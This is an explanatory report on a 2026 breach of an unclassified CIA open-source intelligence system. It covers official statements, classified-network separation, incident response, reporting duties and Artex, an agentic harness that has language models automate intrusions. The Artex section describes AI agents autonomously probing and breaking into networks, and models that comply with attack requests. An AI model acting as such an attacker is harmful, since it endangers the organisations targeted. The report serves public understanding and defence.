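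An ODNI official's statement appeared in two versions, and only the longer one mentions classified systems. In the Times text that The Straits Times carried, the official said there had been no disruptions to critical capabilities, and Stanciuc repeats that version. The longer version, "There have been no disruptions to critical capabilities or classified systems," appears in Inquisitr and in *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026), an article on the website of the Seattle television station KIRO 7. The Times paraphrased the official, so its reporters may have dropped "or classified systems" because they had already written that classified material was safe.

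All the statements below date from 24 November, although KIRO 7 published its article the next morning.

| Speaker | Where the statement appeared | On classified systems or information | On other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA official | Washington Examiner, as quoted by Inquisitr | "No classified systems were impacted" | A "disruption" to an unclassified network, now resolved |
| ODNI official | The Times, in The Straits Times; longer version in KIRO 7 | No disruptions to classified systems (longer version only) | No disruptions to critical capabilities |
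| One person familiar with the incident | AP | The breach did not involve any classified information | Issue resolved |
| One source familiar with the breach | CyberScoop (Starks) | The hack "did not involve our classified networks or classified information" | Limited exposure; "no other systems are currently at risk" |
| US officials and other people familiar with the matter | The Times, in The Straits Times | The breach did not jeopardise classified material | One of them said the issue was resolved |
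| A second source | Nextgov (DiMolfetta) | The disruption did not affect classified systems | Disruption resolved |

### What each claim covers

People sometimes put classified information on unclassified systems. An analyst might, for example, paste a sentence from a secret report into a search box on an unclassified network. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets security rules for the government's most sensitive networks, calls this "spillage" in its glossary. If hackers then copied the sentence, they would have classified information without having touched a classified system.

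The CIA official's statement therefore does not rule out that classified information had been misplaced on the unclassified system. The AP's source, CyberScoop's source and the people who spoke to the Times went further by saying that classified information or material was safe. It is less clear how they could be sure, because somebody would have had to check everything the hackers could reach for misplaced classified material, and nobody has said that the agencies had done so by 24 November.

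The ODNI official spoke only of disruption. The official probably meant the word to cover break-ins, since the CIA official called this break-in a disruption. Taken literally, though, the statement means only that classified systems kept running. It does not rule out spies copying files, because they try not to disrupt anything in case they get noticed. The phrase "critical capabilities" is a bigger problem, because the official did not say which capabilities count as critical. An agency could lose a research tool for a week, along with everything stored on it, without losing a critical capability.

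CyberScoop's source made the broadest claim, that no other systems are "currently at risk". This can't be literally true, since any network connected to the internet is always at some risk, and the FBI was investigating a breach of its own at the time. The source presumably meant that the hackers had not used this system to get into others. Even then, "currently" doesn't rule out that other systems were at risk earlier.

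According to Backus and Miller's summary in Newsweek, the early Times text reported that the breach was believed to have exposed information at other agencies. This can be true without contradicting the officials' claim. If those agencies kept their information on the shared system, the hackers could have exposed it without entering any other network.

### Why did the CIA decline to comment and then comment?

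The CIA formally declined to comment on the same day that one of its officials reassured the Examiner. This arrangement suits an agency because it gets the message out, but leaves no press release to withdraw and no spokesperson to answer for it if the message turns out to be wrong. The AP said its source was "not authorized to speak by name", an unusual phrase that could also describe someone authorized to speak anonymously.

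The statements also resemble each other. The CIA official, the AP's source and Nextgov's second source all said that nothing classified was affected and that the problem was over. The word "disruption" appears in the Examiner, CyberScoop and Nextgov accounts. The agencies may have agreed on what to say, or one person may have spoken to several newsrooms.

Newsweek's one-line summary attributes the statement about classified information to "officials", which makes the support look wider than it is. The article relies on the AP's single source for that statement. The FBI referred Newsweek's questions to the CIA, which did not immediately respond.

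If the officials were wrong, an honest mistake is more likely than a lie. The reporters know who their sources are and would be slow to trust them again after being lied to. The law also requires intelligence agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", so members who heard a different account in a closed briefing could challenge the officials' statement. A mistake is plausible because the agencies had only "recently discovered" the breach, according to the Times. Early accounts of a breach are often wrong because investigators are still reading the logs.

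### How the government separates its classified networks

The design of US government networks is better evidence for the officials' claim than their word alone. KIRO 7, citing the Washington Post, reported that the intelligence agencies' classified systems are generally not connected to the internet. An open-source system has to be connected, which makes it a poor place to keep secrets, and the agencies have other networks for those.

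The best known of these are SIPRNet, which the military and some other departments use for information up to the secret level, and JWICS, which carries top secret intelligence. To a user they look much like the ordinary internet, with email, web pages and search engines, but people can reach them only from approved equipment, usually in a guarded room. Someone who works at several classification levels may have two or three computers under one desk and a switch that connects the screen and keyboard to one at a time.

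The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which the CNSS defines as two systems having no physical connection, with data moved between them only by hand. Installers also keep the wiring apart, because a cable carrying unencrypted secrets gives off faint signals that a nearby cable could pick up and carry out of the building.

The government cannot lay a private cable to every base and embassy, so classified traffic often travels over the same fibre-optic lines as other traffic. The separation on those lines is logical rather than physical, meaning that it depends on encryption and on how engineers have set up the equipment. NSA-approved devices encrypt the data before it leaves a secure site and decrypt it at the other end, so anyone who taps the line in between gets data they cannot read.

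Not all classified networks are completely sealed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the main catalogue of security controls for federal systems, Special Publication 800-53. One control prohibits connecting a classified national security system directly to an external network without a protective device at the boundary. The condition about a device would be unnecessary if classified systems never connected to external networks.

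If the hackers had taken over an administrator's account on the open-source system, they could have read its files, created new users and attacked any machine the system can contact. Those machines would not include servers on a classified network if the agencies followed their own rules. A stolen password for a classified account would not have helped without access to a terminal on that network. To reach a classified network from the open-source system, the hackers would have had to get something through one of the points where data crosses between the two.

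### How open-source data gets onto a classified network

Such crossing points exist because analysts want to see open and secret material together. In the invented example of the foreign pier, an analyst has collected satellite images on the unclassified side and wants to compare them with an intercepted conversation. Nobody has reported whether the breached system had a link to a classified one, or how any such link worked. But the agencies very likely had some way to move material out of the system, since it would otherwise be of limited use to intelligence analysts.

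The simplest way to move images onto a classified machine is by hand. A trained staff member copies them to a blank disc, scans the disc for malicious software, carries it across the room and loads it onto the machine. This is too slow for a feed that delivers thousands of items an hour.

For larger volumes agencies use what the CNSS glossary calls a cross domain solution, a controlled interface that lets people view or transfer information between networks with different security rules. An NSA office sets the requirements for these products and keeps a list of the ones it accepts. Designs vary, but one of the satellite images might cross in roughly this way:

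1. Software on the unclassified side checks that the sender has permission and that the file is of an allowed type.
2. A filter takes the file apart, keeps the grid of pixels and builds a new image file from it. Anything else in the original, such as hidden code, stays behind.
3. Another filter, preferably the work of a different team, checks the new file, so that one programming error does not defeat both.
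4. The file crosses a data diode, a fibre-optic link with a light source at the unclassified end and only a light sensor at the classified end.

The diode makes this useful for protecting secrets because the classified end has no transmitter, so no software error or hacker can make data flow back over the link. This also means the receiving computer can't report a missing piece, so the sender has to transmit spare copies in case some get lost. NIST's catalogue of controls includes both rebuilding files and one-way hardware.

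Data moving from a classified network to an unclassified one usually gets stricter checks than data moving the other way, because a mistake would release a secret. A person may have to read each item before it leaves. Even if hackers got malicious code onto the classified network, they would still need a way to get data out.

These defences have failed before. In 2008 somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and a foreign intelligence agency's code spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, described the case in Foreign Affairs in 2010 and called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever. People were carrying drives between the networks, so the code did not need to get past a diode or a filter.

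Breaches confined to unclassified systems are much more common. In April 2015, the Times reported that hackers whom officials linked to Russia had got into the White House's unclassified network in 2014 and read some of President Obama's emails. The emails were sensitive, but officials said then that the classified network was untouched, and no public evidence has since contradicted them.

### What separation does not prevent

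Even perfect separation between classified and unclassified systems leaves several risks. These risks apply to any system like this one, and the reports contain no evidence that any of them occurred in this breach.

One risk is that false data could move up to classified networks. The filter that rebuilds a satellite image can remove hidden code, but it cannot check whether the picture is true. If hackers could change files as well as read them, they could erase a row of cranes from the image of the pier so that it no longer looked like a container terminal. The altered file would pass every check because all its pixels would be valid, and an analyst who found it on a classified network might trust it more for being there. An official could still say in good faith that the breach had no impact on classified systems.

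The agencies could catch this kind of tampering by comparing their stored files with the vendors' originals. That works well for images and shipping records, which the vendor still has, but not for a social media post that its author deleted months ago. Subtle changes to a few records would also be harder to spot than the deletion of a whole folder.

Hackers could also try to slip malicious code past the filters. The filters can take apart and rebuild a plain image fairly easily, but a PDF or spreadsheet can contain scripts, links and other files, which offer many more places to hide code. The attacker would have to find a flaw in filters that they probably could not examine in advance. A well-funded intelligence service could do this, but it is far harder than breaking into a system that is open to the internet.

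The most likely way around the separation between classified and unclassified systems is through people who use both. Nobody has reported the breached system's user list stolen, but a foreign intelligence service that had it could try to bribe or threaten the analysts on it, who probably hold security clearances. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who in 1985 began selling Moscow the names of Soviet officials secretly spying for the United States, already had access to the secrets he sold, so separating the networks would not have stopped him.

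### Reports that called the systems classified

Some later coverage suggested that the hackers had reached classified systems after all. The clearest example is The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*, dated 5 December. The headline above the article refers to "classified CIA, FBI systems", but the article comes from Reuters, which wrote only of "sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI". The Times had used almost the same words, as quoted by Political Wire.

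The Reuters text uses the word "classified" once, in a different sense, in a passage about where leading AI companies rank on a five-level scale of security against theft. The headline writer most likely took "sensitive" and "classified" to mean the same thing.

In government, "sensitive" and "classified" mean different things. Information that agencies must protect but that falls below the confidential level is called controlled unclassified information, a category President Obama established by executive order in 2010. It includes many tax records, police files and medical details. The FBI database that hackers entered, for example, is sensitive but unclassified. Federal, state and local police use it to share information about criminal suspects, and most local officers have no security clearance. The CIA network that the Times called sensitive is the unclassified open-source system.

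The NSA outage may have added to the confusion, because a reader in a hurry could easily merge a hacked CIA system and a broken classified network into a single event. The AP's report of the breach mentions further down that an internal NSA network for classified information had been offline the week before. Clayton attributed the outage to what appeared to be a failed software update, according to Inquisitr. Inquisitr also cites CNN as reporting that the outage affected a facility in Georgia and that the NSA's most sensitive collection systems kept working.

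### Is there independent evidence?

No independent evidence has confirmed or contradicted the officials so far. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), a post on a small security news site, noted the day after the disclosure that nobody had published the route the hackers took, the software flaw they used or any technical traces of the attack. Outside security companies can often use such details to work out where intruders went after a breach at a business, but they don't have them here.

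Other newsrooms' reports provide no independent evidence about the classified systems. They relay what insiders told reporters, who cannot inspect the network themselves. Reuters could not verify the Times report of 4 December and got no immediate response from the White House or the FBI.

Nobody has contradicted the officials, which counts slightly in their favour. The Times returned to the story ten days later with sources who were willing to discuss the likely culprits. It would very likely have reported any claim from them that the hackers reached classified material, and the accounts of its report mention none. But ten days is not long. After the theft at the Office of Personnel Management, the House oversight committee did not publish its investigation until September 2016, more than a year after the first announcement. A similar investigation, by Congress or an inspector general, is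 probably the public's best chance of having someone outside the affected offices check the officials' account against the logs.

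## How was the disruption contained, and how did the government respond?

The breach involved a disruption that was over by 24 November, according to the CIA official whom Inquisitr quotes and several other anonymous sources. Neither the Times, in the text that The Straits Times carried, nor Starks at CyberScoop reported how long the disruption lasted, whether the agencies took the system offline, or who handled the response.

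It is not clear whether the hackers caused the disruption by breaking something or the agencies caused it by shutting the system down to get them out. A deliberate shutdown is more likely if the hackers were spies, because spies usually want a system to keep running so they can keep reading it. An Agriculture Department employee told the Times that the department took some internal applications offline because of its own breach that month. No such detail has come out about the spy agencies' system.

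Under the government's 2016 plan for cyber incidents, the FBI normally leads the investigation while the Department of Homeland Security helps the victim repair its systems. For the intelligence agencies' own networks, the plan has ODNI manage the response. If the agencies followed it, ODNI coordinated the response to a breach in which it was also a victim. Nobody has reported that they did, and the arrangement may have changed since 2016. The Times refers to "investigators" without naming their agency.

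### Which stages of the response do the statements support?

NIST last revised its guide to handling incidents, Special Publication 800-61, in April 2025. The guide now groups the work under the headings of NIST's broader Cybersecurity Framework, three of which (detect, respond and recover) cover the incident itself. Containing the damage and removing the intruder come under "respond". The 2012 version set out a cycle that ended with a review, but NIST now wants organisations to apply lessons as they learn them, because recovery can take months and another attack may come before it is complete.

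Suppose hackers steal an analyst's password and use it to enter a system like this one. Detection might begin with an alert that the account has logged in from two continents within an hour. Staff then have to work out whether this is an attack, when it started and which files the account opened. The agencies clearly learned of the breach, though nobody has said whether their own staff noticed it or an outsider told them. They had done some analysis by 24 November, if CyberScoop's source had good grounds for calling the exposure limited.

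To contain the attack, staff might disable the analyst's account and disconnect the servers it had reached. But an intruder who loses one account may switch to another that nobody has noticed, so staff sometimes watch for a few days first to find all the ways in, which gives the intruder time to read more files. CyberScoop's source came closest to saying the attack was contained, stating that no other systems were "currently at risk".

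To remove the hackers, staff also have to delete any malicious software, close accounts the hackers created, replace passwords and keys they could have copied, and fix the weakness that let them in. No official has publicly mentioned any of these steps, though those who called the issue "resolved" may have meant to include them.

The public statements give stronger evidence of recovery, the return to normal use, than of any other part of the response. A source's statement that a disruption is over most naturally means that analysts can use the system again. Beyond restoring access, NIST advises organisations to check that backups are clean before restoring from them, check the restored system, and declare the recovery finished only when it meets criteria they have set. Nobody has said whether the agencies took these steps, and the agencies have not announced a review of the breach.

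### Why a working system may still have an intruder

A hacker with an administrator's account can create other accounts, copy the keys that programs use to log in to each other, or hide a small program that contacts the hacker's server once a month. If staff disable the stolen account and restart the system, analysts can get back to work while the other accounts, copied keys and hidden program still give the hacker access.

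This happened at the Office of Personnel Management in 2014. That spring, its staff were watching a hacker inside the network, and on 27 May they carried out a large clean-up to expel the hacker. But a second hacker had entered on 7 May with a contractor's login. According to the House oversight committee's 2016 report, the second hacker survived the clean-up and copied the background-check files that summer. The agency did not discover this second intrusion until April 2015.

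The State Department had similar trouble after a hack led it to shut down its unclassified email for a weekend in November 2014. Employees soon had email again, but the Wall Street Journal reported the following February that the department had still not got the hackers out.

Restoring service also does not undo copying, so hackers would still have any files they downloaded before the agencies expelled them. Logs could show whether they downloaded any, but these are harder to interpret for an open-source intelligence system because it exchanges traffic with outside websites all day.

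Officials can say more than "resolved" without giving much away. In December 2024 the Treasury Department wrote to the Senate Banking Committee about hackers who had entered some of its workstations through a contractor's remote-support service. The department gave the date the contractor had told it about the breach. It also said that the hackers had used a stolen key, that the service was offline, and that it had no evidence the hackers still had access to its information. An inspector general could check each of those claims, but would struggle to check "the issue has been resolved" without first asking what the official meant.

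### Do the agencies have to tell Congress?

Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, an agency must notify several congressional committees of a "major incident" within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that one has occurred, and must send updates as it learns more. For a breach of personal information, the agency must also send a notice within 30 days of discovering the breach, including an estimate of how many people it affected.

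The agency decides whether an incident is major, using a definition from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). An incident qualifies if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy or certain other public interests, such as civil liberties. In recent years OMB has also counted any breach of the personal information of 100,000 or more people. Within one hour of deciding that an incident is major, the agency must tell OMB and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that helps civilian agencies defend their networks.

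If the exposure really was limited, the CIA could reasonably decide that the breach was not major. That decision would be harder to defend if the hackers had read months of analysts' searches. The hackers' identity can matter too. Treasury called its 2024 breach major because its policy treats any intrusion by an "advanced persistent threat" (a skilled, well-funded group, usually working for a government) as major. An agency with the same policy might have to reconsider an incident once it became confident that such a group was responsible.

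Intelligence systems come under partly different rules. Under the 2014 act, an unclassified system counts as a "national security system" if its use "involves intelligence activities". An open-source analysis system probably qualifies, though the agencies have not said how they categorise this one. OMB and CISA have much less authority over national security systems. Under a 2022 presidential memorandum, agencies must instead report compromises of these systems to the NSA's director, who oversees their security across the government. For the 30-day notice, the 2014 act requires intelligence agencies to inform only the "appropriate" committees, presumably the intelligence committees and perhaps a few others.

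The National Security Act also requires intelligence agencies to keep the House and Senate intelligence committees informed of their activities, including any "significant intelligence failure". It sets no fixed deadline and allows agencies to protect sources and methods.

If the agencies had concluded by 24 November that this was a major incident, the seven-day deadline fell on 1 December at the latest. Neither the Times's November report nor a Reuters report of 5 December, republished as AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026), mentioned a notice or briefing to Congress. This is only weak evidence that the agencies had not told Congress, because such notices often stay private. The deadline is also less strict than it sounds, since Treasury's letter to the Senate was dated 22 days after the contractor's warning.

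### What CISA and the FBI advised

The government's public guidance in the following days was for organisations in general. Neither CISA nor the FBI presented it as an account of how the spy agencies had responded.

On 30 November, CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a short alert about Artex and similar tools, which use AI agents to automate parts of an attack. CISA wrote that it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving these tools at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It named no victims, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected, Greig reported in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026). The breach of the intelligence system may not be among these incidents, since CISA does not normally defend the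 intelligence agencies' networks.

According to CISA, these tools rely on techniques and weaknesses that hackers already used, but let them attack faster and hit more targets. Most of its advice is therefore familiar: install security updates quickly, give each account only the access it needs, and divide networks so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the rest. It also recommends login methods that resist phishing, such as a physical key that works only with the genuine website, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in.

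Some of CISA's advice is hard to apply to an open-source intelligence system. Its first recommendation is to limit what faces the internet, which such a system can do only up to a point. It also tells defenders to look for unusual outgoing traffic. This is easy on a payroll server, which should contact only a few known addresses, but much harder on a system built to visit thousands of foreign websites. Where an organisation cannot remove the exposure, CISA recommends "compensating controls", which are other protections that make up for it.

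Two of CISA's recommendations would help investigators work out what an intruder did. One is to send logs to a separate, protected system, where a hacker who takes over the original machine cannot erase them. The other is to practise collecting evidence quickly, including the contents of a computer's memory. Memory is lost when the machine is switched off, so shutting it down to stop an attack can destroy the best record of what happened.

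CISA had asked organisations to designate people who could carry out containment actions approved in advance. That saves the time spent finding a manager, but somebody still has to act. *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), an FBI public notice of 5 December, goes further and recommends that core containment actions happen automatically. It says software should revoke stolen credentials (passwords, keys and other proofs of identity) and isolate affected systems, and staff should review the activity afterwards.

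The argument for automation is speed. Greig reported that Canadian officials had dealt with cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. If an alert arrives at 2 am, the engineer on call takes 40 minutes to reach a computer, and getting permission to disconnect a server takes another hour, more than half of that time is gone. A program could revoke the compromised account within seconds of the alert.

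The program will sometimes be wrong, though. An analyst who runs hundreds of searches during a coup may look like an automated attacker and lose access just when the agency needs the results. A hacker who worked out the rule could also trigger it on purpose and lock out half the staff. An agency could reduce the harm by letting software suspend single accounts, which staff can restore in a minute, and having people decide whether to shut down a whole shared system. The FBI does not make this distinction, but its advice allows it.

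The bureau also wants organisations to replace permanent machine credentials with short-lived tokens that allow only specific tasks. A token that expires after 15 minutes is useless to a hacker who tries it a day after stealing it. An automated attack might use it within seconds, so the limit on tasks also matters.

The FBI also recommends that no internal system that reads untrusted material should be able to change records or settings without human approval, to guard against instructions hidden in outside data. This is especially relevant to open-source intelligence work, because an AI assistant that summarises foreign websites constantly reads untrusted material.

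The FBI notice appeared the day after the second Times report, but it does not establish how anyone broke into the spy agencies' system. The FBI names no victims and gives no count of incidents, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of the notice, *FBI* (2026). The bureau had also been promoting a six-step programme called Countershift, which its director, Kash Patel, posted about on 1 December. Patel said the programme was meant to help organisations prepare, respond faster and report intrusions more easily, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

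### Clayton becomes acting cyber director

Clayton was appointed acting national cyber director before the breach became public, so the appointment may not have been a response to it. The national cyber director is the president's chief adviser on cybersecurity and coordinates policy across the government. Sean Cairncross left that job on 19 November, and accounts of his departure conflict. A person close to the White House told Reuters that he had been "fired" (Daily Maverick, *Trump ousts cyber director after tech outages spark criticism*, 2026). Hanson (2026), in *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos*, relays an Axios report in which two sources called the departure amicable. Two White House officials told Axios that Stephen Miller, the president's chief of staff, had pushed Cairncross out, and one of them cited Cairncross's lack of "strong cyber credentials".

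The White House announced on 20 November that Trump had chosen Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as national cyber director (*President Trump Taps Pentagon Cyber Chief Kirsten Davies as National Cyber Director*, 2026). She was at first going to run the office in an acting capacity. Trump then decided to nominate her for the permanent post, citing "overwhelming" support from industry and government leaders, a White House official told Matishak (*'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar*, 2026). Clayton would fill the post until the Senate confirmed Davies, Axios reported on the evening of 22 November, Washington time (Isenstadt and Curi, *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy*, 2026).

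Officials may already have known about the breach by then, but the published explanations concern the outages, Cairncross's credentials and the Senate calendar. Two sources told Axios that the White House wanted time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats took control of the Senate in January.

Clayton already had two large jobs, as director of national intelligence since August and as coordinator of the government's AI policy. Adding the cyber post could help, since the same person would receive intelligence about foreign hackers and coordinate the policy response. But the head of one of the breached agencies is now coordinating the government's cyber policy while investigators are still working out what happened. Davies, who will advise him until her confirmation, has far more experience running computer security.

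### Is a breach like this routine?

Clayton made the administration's case on ABC on 22 November, before the spy agencies' breach was public. "Cyberprobing, cyberincidents, they have been part of the American economy" for a long time, he said, and the FBI was dealing with its own incident "in the ordinary course". On Fox News the same day, however, he warned that AI was giving malicious actors more powerful tools and said that critical infrastructure would need upgrades, Isenstadt and Curi report.

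Federal figures support his point that incidents are common. Agencies reported 32,211 in the 2023 fiscal year, according to OMB, and classed 11 as major. Most of the rest were minor, such as phishing emails or violations of an agency's rules on computer use. A break-in at a system used by several spy agencies is less ordinary than those, even if it falls short of the legal definition of a major incident.

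Critics of the "routine" view say the threat has changed. The Times reported in November that the run of intrusions had made current and former intelligence officials more concerned. In its December report, officials and cybersecurity specialists largely saw the breaches as a precursor to a rapidly worsening threat, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI and CIA, Using AI* (2026). Companies that help victims recover told Reuters they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, Greig reported. An increase that large across several companies is hard to dismiss, though the figures cover the companies' own customers and may partly reflect new business.

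Clayton and the critics can both be right, since breaches have long been common and may now be growing more common. CISA could help settle the question for federal agencies by publishing its monthly counts of AI-assisted incidents.

The argument in Congress is mostly about CISA. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the news in the second Times report "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild the agency. In the report AsiaOne carried, Reuters described CISA as depleted by job cuts and without a Senate-confirmed leader for nearly two years. CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to YAC News' *CIA and ODNI system hacked after FBI and USDA breaches* (2026). Trump has nominated Michael LoSapio, security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead the agency, Nextgov reported.

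A stronger CISA would do more for the Agriculture Department, whose networks it helps to protect, than for the CIA. It might have helped the spy agencies indirectly by spotting the same tools in attacks on civilian departments and warning everyone sooner. CISA issued its alert 17 days after the FBI's first warning about Artex. The gap could be due to a staff shortage or to an agreement that the FBI would go first. CISA declined to comment to Reuters.

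## What is Artex, and was it used in this breach?

Artex is a program that uses AI agents to automate much of the work of breaking into a computer network. Its developer released it for security testing, and within weeks hackers were using it for attacks. The hackers who entered the open-source system probably used it too, but the public evidence for that is little more than statements by anonymous officials.

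### From release to FBI alert

According to the FBI's alert of 13 November, an account called "Autumn-27" published Artex in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) puts the release in August. The FBI estimated that within ten weeks the project had 1,500 to 2,000 "stars", which GitHub users give to bookmark code they like. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew the code on 8 October, they began on 30 July, so the two release dates may be only days apart.

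Greig, citing the Wall Street Journal, identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. The developer's stated aim was to help organisations find weaknesses in systems they had permission to test. Many companies pay for these penetration tests, in which a specialist tries to break into systems listed in a contract and then reports what worked. A criminal would take many of the same steps. The main difference is the owner's permission, which a program cannot reliably verify.

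The FBI says attackers have used Artex since at least August, in sectors including finance, government, healthcare and law. The Times reported, in the article carried by The Straits Times, that by late November researchers had linked Artex to scores of attacks on businesses worldwide.

On 8 October the developer posted a statement on GitHub denying responsibility for crimes that others had committed with Artex, and promising to stop updating it and to close the source code. *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) quotes a machine translation of the statement. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, denied any knowledge of the attacks.

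Withdrawing the code did little to stop Artex circulating, because anyone who had downloaded it could alter and republish it. In November the FBI listed modified copies, localised versions and archived originals that were still available, along with a paid edition called ARTEX PRO. The original interface is in Chinese, but other developers have released versions in other languages, according to Microsoft as cited in ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026). Some copies may be risky to use. One contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever planted it, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

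The FBI issued its alert on the day flights were grounded nationwide, one day after a widespread Microsoft 365 outage. Four days later, *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) reported that no evidence linked Artex to any of the outages.

### How Artex works

Artex is a "harness" for a language model. A language model by itself only produces text. The harness runs some of that text as commands and sends the results back to the model. Adam Meyers, who tracks hackers for the security company CrowdStrike, told ABC News to think of a language model as the engine of a car. In that comparison, the harness is the rest of the car.

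Suppose a shipping company hires a tester to find out whether an outsider could reach its customer records. The tester types that goal in ordinary language and names the company's systems as the target. Artex divides the job among several specialized agents. One might list the company's internet-facing services while another looks for weak points in them. The language model reads the results and chooses what to try next, and an agent tries it. This cycle repeats until the agents reach the records or have nothing left to try. According to the FBI, the user may have little to do after setting the goal.

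The ordinary scanners that security teams have used for decades run through a fixed list of checks and leave a person to act on the results, while an agent can change course by itself. In its notice of 5 December, the FBI gave two typical signs of this behaviour: the agent modifies and resends a failed request within moments, and it quickly uses newly discovered credentials.

Artex has no language model of its own, so the operator has to connect one. The FBI's list of compatible models includes the American models Claude, GPT and Grok and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. Attackers mostly choose Chinese models, especially the DeepSeek Flash family. According to the FBI, they do so because these models are capable enough, are fairly cheap, and show no sign of refusing requests that look like penetration testing. Price matters because the agents query the model at every step. Deciding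 what to refuse is difficult for every AI company because a legitimate tester and a criminal may type the same request.

The FBI's finding comes from attackers' installations that researchers managed to examine. Hackers who hide their systems better may prefer other models.

Some attackers use stolen keys to access AI models without paying. If they have a steady supply of keys, an expensive model costs them no more than a cheap one. Greig reported on 13 November that Amazon had found groups with links to China using Artex to steal keys to AI services. The groups then used the stolen keys to run the AI that searched for more.

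### What attackers have done with it

The FBI's best-known figure is that some attackers took under three hours to go from picking a target to having privileged access (powers like an administrator's). The figure probably repeats an October report by Microsoft that one hacking group had done this several times, and so is not a separate measurement.

Neither organisation gave a typical time. Human hackers can also be quick. CrowdStrike found that in 2024 criminals took an average of 48 minutes to spread from the first machine they entered to another, but that figure excludes the time they took to get in. The three hours for Artex include finding a way in, which can take people days or weeks.

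Financially motivated hackers used Artex against financial institutions in South Korea and took the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. That is serious but not unusual. In 2025, before Artex existed, hackers stole data on about 23 million customers of the South Korean phone company SK Telecom. So far, Artex has mattered more for the number of attacks a small group can run at once than for the size of any single theft. The security company Zscaler traced one Artex campaign to dozens of industries in several countries, Greig reported in October. Amazon described another in which attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges.

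The third figure is the number of consoles, the web pages from which operators control Artex. By early November Censys, a company that scans the internet, had found more than 1,600 that outsiders could see. Each is an installation rather than an attack. Some may belong to honest testers or to researchers studying the tool, and one group could run twenty of them. The FBI thinks the real total is much higher, because a scan cannot detect consoles behind a firewall, where a careful operator would put them.

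### Did hackers enter 2,250 organisations or only try to?

One figure in the FBI's alert, about ConnectWise, changed within a week. ConnectWise makes software for managing other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service protects data that customers keep in Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so it has ongoing permission to access their accounts. In October hackers used stolen Cloud Backup credentials to target those customers. Security specialists call this a supply chain attack, because the hackers go through a supplier to reach the organisations it serves.

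The FBI first wrote that the compromise "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants". A tenant is one organisation's private area within a cloud service. Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a Kansas news site's 19 November reprint of the alert, says instead that the compromise "resulted in attempted sign-ins" to the same number of tenants. The FBI had most likely corrected its text, since a local news site would have no reason to rewrite that one phrase.

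The first version suggests that the hackers could get into more than 2,250 organisations, but the second could be true even if they got into none.

The confusion may have started with the word "reach". Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, quotes Microsoft as writing that the hackers used Artex to "reach more than 2,250 tenants". The figure comes from Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), a report of 21 October. "Reach" could mean that the hackers got into the tenants or only that they tried to. The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* already used the more cautious reading, "attempted sign-ins".

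The cautious reading also fits Microsoft's other findings better. The company wrote that most of the group's targeting failed, although the hackers gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". On 11 October alone it counted more than 111,000 failed log-ons. Nearly 98% of the activity met a lockout, which blocks log-ons to an account after too many wrong passwords. The hackers failed more than 1,000 times on each of 48 accounts, where a person would probably have given up much sooner.

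Microsoft also reported a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, which news coverage repeated widely. At that rate, 111,000 attempts would take about 38 minutes. If the two figures describe the same activity, 2,900 a minute was a peak, not a rate the hackers sustained all day. The rate is also weak evidence that they used AI, because a simple script can make 48 attempts a second, which is far too fast for a language model to reason about each one. A model may still have chosen the accounts and started the script.

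### Fast but easy to notice

Artex can generate thousands of failed sign-ins, and the FBI describes its traffic as noisy enough to set off alerts. But the FBI also warns that an attack may be over before defenders can organise a response.

The speed has drawbacks, according to Joe Lin, chief executive of Twenty, an American company that specialises in offensive hacking. "You're trading off on stealth, and you're trading off on depth," he told Nextgov, as Constantin reports. "Depth" presumably means how thoroughly hackers explore a network and establish themselves in it. Thieves who want a customer database may not need much of either. Spies usually want both, because a year of undetected access is more useful to them than the files they could take in an afternoon. Lin has a commercial interest in the view that good hacking takes more than free software, but the failed log-ons that Microsoft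 counted support his point about stealth.

The point about depth is more doubtful, because Microsoft found that attackers had lasting access at many organisations. Amazon executives were also less reassuring about stealth. In *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported their view that attackers can move quickly and blend in, even when the tools leave recognisable traces. These views are easier to reconcile if one part of an attack is easy to detect and another is not. Finding a working password may take thousands of attempts, but someone who then signs in with it looks much like an employee. An operator could also use Artex only to get in, then continue by hand.

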